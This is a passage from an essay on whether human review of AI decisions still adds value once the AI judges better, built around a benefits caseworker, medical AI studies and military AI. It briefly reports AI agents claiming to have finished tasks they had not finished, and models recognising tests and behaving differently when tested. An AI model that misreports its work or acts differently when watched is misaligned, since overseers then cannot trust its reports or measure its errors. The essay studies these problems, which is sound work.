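Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone than before it arrived. Inexperienced doctors found significantly more while they had it. Their rate also looks higher afterwards than at the start, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The study can't rule out a modest loss of skill, and the practice the inexperienced doctors gained throughout could have hidden one, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. The Polish doctors still had the software for some examinations, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Perhaps people look less carefully when they are used to having help nearby, and recover when they know it is gone. On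 this evidence, loss of skill is a reasonable worry for the benefits agency but not an established effect.

### From written cases to real work

Most of these experiments used short written cases, and nobody's health depended on the answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that this is true of most randomised research on AI and diagnosis. In a written case, somebody has already picked out the facts they thought relevant, whereas the caseworker has to find them in forty pages.

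Errors were also far more common in the experiments. The radiologists got wrong advice in 30% of test cases and the physicians in Pakistan in half, whereas only 2% of the benefits agent's proposals are wrong. People who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, so they may catch a larger share than the caseworker would. But researchers often choose errors that sound convincing, and some real errors may be easier to spot, which could raise the caseworker's share.

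Rates measured in one setting can transfer badly to another, and those from Chanda and colleagues' experiment are an example. If the caseworker, like the physicians in that experiment, caught a third of the agent's errors and went wrong on a tenth of its correct proposals, she would catch two errors a day and reject about 31 correct proposals. Catching two errors is plausible, but rejecting 31 correct proposals probably isn't, because the physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while the caseworker starts from the proposal and has no time to form a strong view of her own.

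Some evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI. So reviewers who are easily misled in an experiment can still be part of a system that works well. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor can look at a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and the agent's proposals are more like diagnoses than marked spots.

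Another trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

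Reviewers in real work can also fail to notice that a system is bad. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then examined more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its warnings were false. Doctors and nurses had been seeing those warnings every day, but only one patient at a time, as the caseworker sees her files.

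## Whether human review keeps its purpose when the AI judges better

Once the AI agent judges better than the caseworker, her review changes nothing if she always follows the agent, and usually makes the decision worse if she overrules it.

Whether overruling does more harm than good depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the caseworker catches, and f the share of correct proposals that she wrongly rejects. On average, she removes c × e errors per proposal and adds f × (1 − e). Her review lowers the number of errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

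Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of the agent's errors and rejects only 1% of its correct proposals. If the agent is wrong on 2% of the day's 300 files, she catches on average 1.8 of the 6 errors but rejects 2.94 of the 294 correct proposals, so the day's errors rise from 6 to 7.14. If the agent were wrong 10% of the time, she would reduce the errors from 30 to 23.7.

| | Wrongful stops | Payments wrongly continued | Total errors | Harm if a wrongful stop counts five times |
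|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, no review | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 2% wrong, with review | 4.2 | 2.94 | 7.14 | 23.94 |
| 10% wrong, no review | 30 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| 10% wrong, with review | 21 | 2.7 | 23.7 | 107.7 |

The caseworker is equally skilled in both cases, but 77% of her rejections are right with the worse agent and only 38% with the better one. At this skill level, she reduces total errors only if the agent is wrong on more than about 3.2% of proposals. An agency that upgrades its agent could therefore turn a review that reduces errors into one that adds them, even if the caseworker is as careful as before.

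Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, but a wrongful stop can make a family lose its home, while a wrongly continued payment costs the agency some money. If a wrongful stop is five times as bad, the caseworker's review reduces the day's harm from 30 to 23.94, even with the better agent. The review reduces harm as long as a wrongful stop is more than about 1.6 times as bad. If the agent keeps improving and her skill stays the same, her wrong rejections will do more harm than the errors she catches would have once the agent's error rate falls below about 0.7%, even if a wrongful stop is five times as bad.

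The agency could also build the same weighting into the agent. At five to one, a stop does more harm than good on average if its chance of being wrong exceeds one in six, so the agent could drop every proposal above that threshold. This might protect families as well as the caseworker does, but only if the agent can estimate that chance accurately. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was wrong.

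### How much of the decision is hers

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person adds to a machine's output. Their measure is H(X|Y)/H(X), where X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

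A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that never varies has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left about the person's choice once we know the machine's output. The ratio is 0 if we can always predict her choice from the output, and 1 if the output doesn't help at all.

Suppose the agent recommends stopping half of all payments and continuing the other half, and the caseworker agrees with it 80% of the time, disagreeing at random. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72, so her score is 0.72. If she agrees 99% of the time, her score is 0.08. The measure works only if the agent's recommendations vary. If the agent always recommends stopping, knowing its recommendation doesn't help us predict her choice, and she scores 1 as long as she sometimes rejects it.

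Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a person who decides whether to fire. The person and the machine each have a sensitivity, meaning how well their evidence separates targets from non-targets. Douer and Meyer assume that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has evidence unrelated to the machine's. Even so, her influence falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice her own, and it is close to zero once the machine's is more than three times her own. When the two are equally sensitive, her influence is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor. Her influence is the same whether she has to approve each attack or can only call it off, because she has the same information either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

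The person in this model uses the machine as well as anyone could, so a low score does not mean she has done badly. A caseworker who tosses a coin for each file scores 1, the maximum, but with 300 proposals, six of them wrong, she would approve about three wrong ones and reject about 147 correct ones. The measure captures how independent she is of the machine, so an agency could maximise it by hiring people who ignore the agent.

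A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), adds measures for a single past decision. One partly answers the coin-toss objection by scoring how reasonable an action was given what the person knew. The score is e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action), where U is expected utility, so the best action scores 1 and worse ones score less. Suppose a wrongful stop has a utility of −5 and a wrongly continued payment −1, and the caseworker knows only that 2% of proposals are wrong. Approving then has an expected utility of −0.1 and rejecting −0.98. If she rejects because of the coin toss, she scores e^−0.88, or about 0.41.

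But if we write the same harms as 50 and 10, her score falls to about 0.0002. Only the units have changed, so the score means little until someone chooses a scale. An agency that wanted to make her rejection look foolish could do so by choosing a large scale.

### Knowing something the AI agent doesn't

A weaker judge can still improve on a better one if she has different evidence. Suppose the caseworker phones a claimant whose payment the agent proposes to stop. If the claimant is still ill, the call suggests so 80% of the time, and if the claimant has recovered, it wrongly suggests illness 5% of the time. A call that suggests illness raises the chance that the proposal is wrong from 2% to about 25%. The agent is still probably right, but if a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a wrongly continued payment, a 25% chance of error is high enough to justify rejecting the proposal.

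Relying on such evidence is a problem because the agency can usually give it to the AI agent too. The AI agent could read a transcript of the call, or perhaps make the call itself. Douer and Meyer expect people to contribute less as the technology develops. Some claimants may tell a person things they wouldn't tell software, but a caseworker who spends 96 seconds on each file doesn't have time to phone them.

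The reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the agent's view, which is a version of an older question about experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. According to preemptionism, a person should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable authority. The argument is that the authority has the better track record, so she will be right less often if she mixes in her own view. Lange defends a total evidence view, on which the authority's verdict is a weighty reason that she adds to her own. He thinks AI makes preemptionism riskier, because people can't easily see how a system reached its answer and may assume that it has already considered everything they know.

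In practice, Lange would have people defer to a reliable system by default but withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds. At the benefits agency, these might be:

- The case is outside the area in which the system has proved itself, such as an illness that nobody tested it on.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as the memo about illnesses that come and go.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
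- The caseworker has evidence that the agent plausibly didn't consider, such as a letter that arrived this morning.

The track-record argument seems right for evidence the agent has already weighed well. If she and the agent have read the same medical report and the agent reads such reports better, her own reading will mostly add mistakes. The argument fails for the letter, which the agent didn't judge.

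Selective deference can also do better than always deferring or reviewing everything. Thirty of the day's files involve an illness that comes and goes, and they contain three of the six errors. If the caseworker reviews only those 30, catching 30% of errors and wrongly rejecting 1% of correct proposals as before, the day's errors fall from 6 to 5.37. When she reviewed all 300 files, they rose to 7.14. With 16 minutes for each of the 30 files, she would probably catch more than 30% of the errors.

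This is a good answer to the dilemma as long as the caseworker can tell which files are exceptions, but she may be worse at judging that than the agent. If she sees something unusual in every second file, she will still have to review half of them.

Lange presents the view as a reason, independent of moral or political values, to keep humans in control. I'd be more cautious, because on his account the conflicting authority can be another AI system, and software might also recognise unfamiliar illnesses and late letters.

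The argument therefore supports checking the agent, but the checker does not have to be a person. He also hopes that the approach will preserve people's skills. A caseworker who defers on 270 of 300 files would still get some practice from the other 30, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

### Disagreeing about values

The caseworker may accept the agent's reading of the medical evidence and still reject its proposal. Suppose the agency told the agent to "find savings", so it proposes stopping benefits whenever recovery is more likely than not. She may agree that the claimant has probably recovered, but think that isn't certain enough to justify risking a family's home.

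Douer and Meyer's weapon model gives this some support. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person and both weigh errors in much the same way, her influence is under 10%. If their thresholds for firing differ more than tenfold, her influence rises to 40–50%, because a rational person relies less on an adviser whose priorities differ from her own, even a well-informed one.

But a caseworker who despises claimants would also have more influence by this measure, because her priorities differ from the agent's too. A caseworker's influence is valuable only if her priorities are better than the agent's, or if she has more right to act on them. In a public agency, the law should largely settle how strong the evidence must be. If the agent applies the wrong standard, it makes more sense to correct its instructions once than to rely on a caseworker to correct the results 300 times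 a day, though she may still be the first to notice that the standard is wrong.

### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In difficult mathematics, a human or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a comparatively simple program called a proof checker can verify every step. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can then rely on it. She still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people intended, but for that she only needs to understand the question.

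Most consequential decisions have no proof of this kind. The caseworker can confirm that the agency sent the notice on time, or that a sentence the agent quotes is on page forty, but no program can prove from a medical report that someone has recovered. The parts she can check may also make her too confident about the rest, much as genuine sources led physicians to accept wrong answers in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

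The agency could instead test the agent on old files whose right answers are known. This doesn't require anyone to judge as well as the agent, but the agent must treat test files like real ones. Newer Anthropic models often suspect they are being tested. If the benefits agent recognised a test and took more care over it, the agency would underestimate the agent's error rate.

A random audit of real decisions avoids that problem, as long as the agent can't tell which files the auditors will choose. An auditor who spends 20 minutes on each file could check 480 in 20 working days, and should find about ten errors if the agent is wrong 2% of the time. But if the agent judges better than the auditor, some of the errors she reports will be her own, and she will miss some real ones. The agency would then need evidence from outside the file, such as a new medical examination.

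### Deciding the rules instead of the cases

People could also judge the agent's rules instead of individual cases. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that oversight of AI agents must begin before the agent acts. If a person approves every step, there is little point in having an agent, but if she only looks for patterns afterwards, some harms will already have happened.

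Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. But most of them are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would have objected to the pattern, though not to any single decision.

Baum and colleagues want the director to write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. At the benefits agency, the agenda might require the agent to hand over any file in which two doctors disagree. The director could spend a week on a rule that covers 75,000 files a year, whereas the caseworker has 96 seconds for each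 file.

This makes better use of human judgment, because deciding how much doubt should block a stop is a different task from reading medical evidence. But the dilemma could return if AI also becomes better at writing rules, because the director might then do best to accept whatever agenda it drafts. Baum and colleagues' account suggests, as a partial reply, that the agenda expresses commitments that come with her role and that she has to justify to others. That explains why she should answer for the rules, but it doesn't show that her changes would improve them.

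Rules can also create an illusion of control. An agency could produce an impressive agenda, hold monthly inspections and change nothing. Baum and colleagues say their requirements make this illusion easier to identify but don't prevent it. Inspection also depends on accurate records, and they cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They suggest testing draft rules in simulations, which works only if the agent behaves the same way there as in real work. They think an agency that can't meet the requirements for a high-risk system should wait before using it.

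Another objection concerns luck. Two directors might write equally careful rules, but only one might meet a case that neither foresaw. Baum and colleagues reply that both are answerable for harms within their roles, whatever happens, and that the unlucky one may have a good excuse. Their account covers a single person in charge of an agent, so it would need more work to fit an agency where a legislature, a director and several managers all shape the rules.

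### Answering to the person affected

Review may have purposes other than accuracy. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that debates about oversight usually focus on the professional who uses the system. For Ji, it also matters whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and influence it. On this view, the family might be entitled to a human decision-maker even if she adds nothing to the agent's accuracy.

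Baum and colleagues similarly hold that the people the rules were meant to protect can demand an answer. But a caseworker who deferred to the agent can tell them little except that the agent is usually right. The director who set the rules could explain more, even if no one had approved the stop beforehand. Answerability therefore requires someone who can respond to the family, and final review doesn't guarantee that there is one.

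A review at the family's request would serve this purpose better, and it could also reduce errors. Suppose each stop takes effect after 30 days, and 80% of the families facing a wrongful stop object, along with 10% of the others. The caseworker would get about 34 files a day, with 14 minutes for each file, and 14% of them would involve a wrongful stop. Even if she still caught only 30% of the errors and wrongly rejected 1% of the correct proposals, the number of errors a day would fall from 6 to about 4.9. The families could also tell her things that aren't in the file.

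About one family a day would face a wrongful stop without objecting, perhaps because someone was too ill to read the letter. Ji points out that disadvantaged people are the least able to cope when an AI-guided decision goes wrong. An agency that relied on objections would have to look for people who don't object.

### Weapons

If an agency wrongly stops a family's payments, the family can object within 30 days and the agency can repay the money. A person killed by a weapon can't object or be compensated. An enemy also has strong reason to make the battlefield unlike the conditions in which the weapon was tested. Human review therefore seems especially important for weapons, but some have to act too quickly for a person to review their decisions.

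US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, including a narrower statement that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That wording might not cover a ship's automatic missile defences, which a promise about "any" military decision would seem to cover.

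*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump opposed global AI rules, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A human veto can reduce harm even when the weapon identifies targets far more accurately than the person reviewing them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the targets it proposes is wrong, and the reviewer catches only 5% of the wrong ones while rejecting 2% of the right ones. Her veto reduces harm if a wrongful strike is more than about 400 times as bad as a missed target. That could be true when the target is a house that the army could also attack tomorrow. It is much less plausible when the target is a missile about to hit a crowded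 ship.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) argues that if a weapon works better without a person approving each target, safety can't justify requiring that approval. She also sees little moral difference between choosing a single target and defining a group of targets when the evidence is equally good. Critics of autonomous weapons reply that leaving such a decision to a machine fails to respect human dignity. Davidovic shares their concern for civilians but worries that "pretend human control" will distract people from better protections.

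Her reason is partly how armies test weapons. In her example, a system correctly identifies a target, but operators keep distrusting it because a nearby object looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the operators make fewer mistakes. Repeated often enough, such changes make both the operators and the display favor agreement with the machine, and remove the independent information operators would need to notice that it has mistaken a real school bus for a target. Operators could then become moral crumple zones, blamed for strikes they had little chance of preventing.

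Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon without watching it, by limiting where, when and against what it can act. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander who knows this could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop, and that demanding human control over every attack would also rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

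This is the same shift from judging cases to setting rules, applied to weapons, and it works best when the limits are narrow. A commander can foresee a good deal about one field during one night, but much less about a whole province over a month. Even in the field, a farmer might drive out at night to rescue a neighbour, and nothing would stop a weapon that can't recognise a tractor from firing on him. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, because people couldn't rely on the limits they had set.

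He also has a fairly undemanding idea of control. On his view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using that control recklessly. This makes it easier to hold the person responsible, but it also means that control over a weapon does little by itself to protect anyone.

The wording of the US–China agreement allows human involvement to mean either setting limits in advance or approving each strike. Under the first reading, a commander could be "involved" in a strike that happens hours later without their knowledge. Under the second, an army could comply by giving an officer a few seconds per target.
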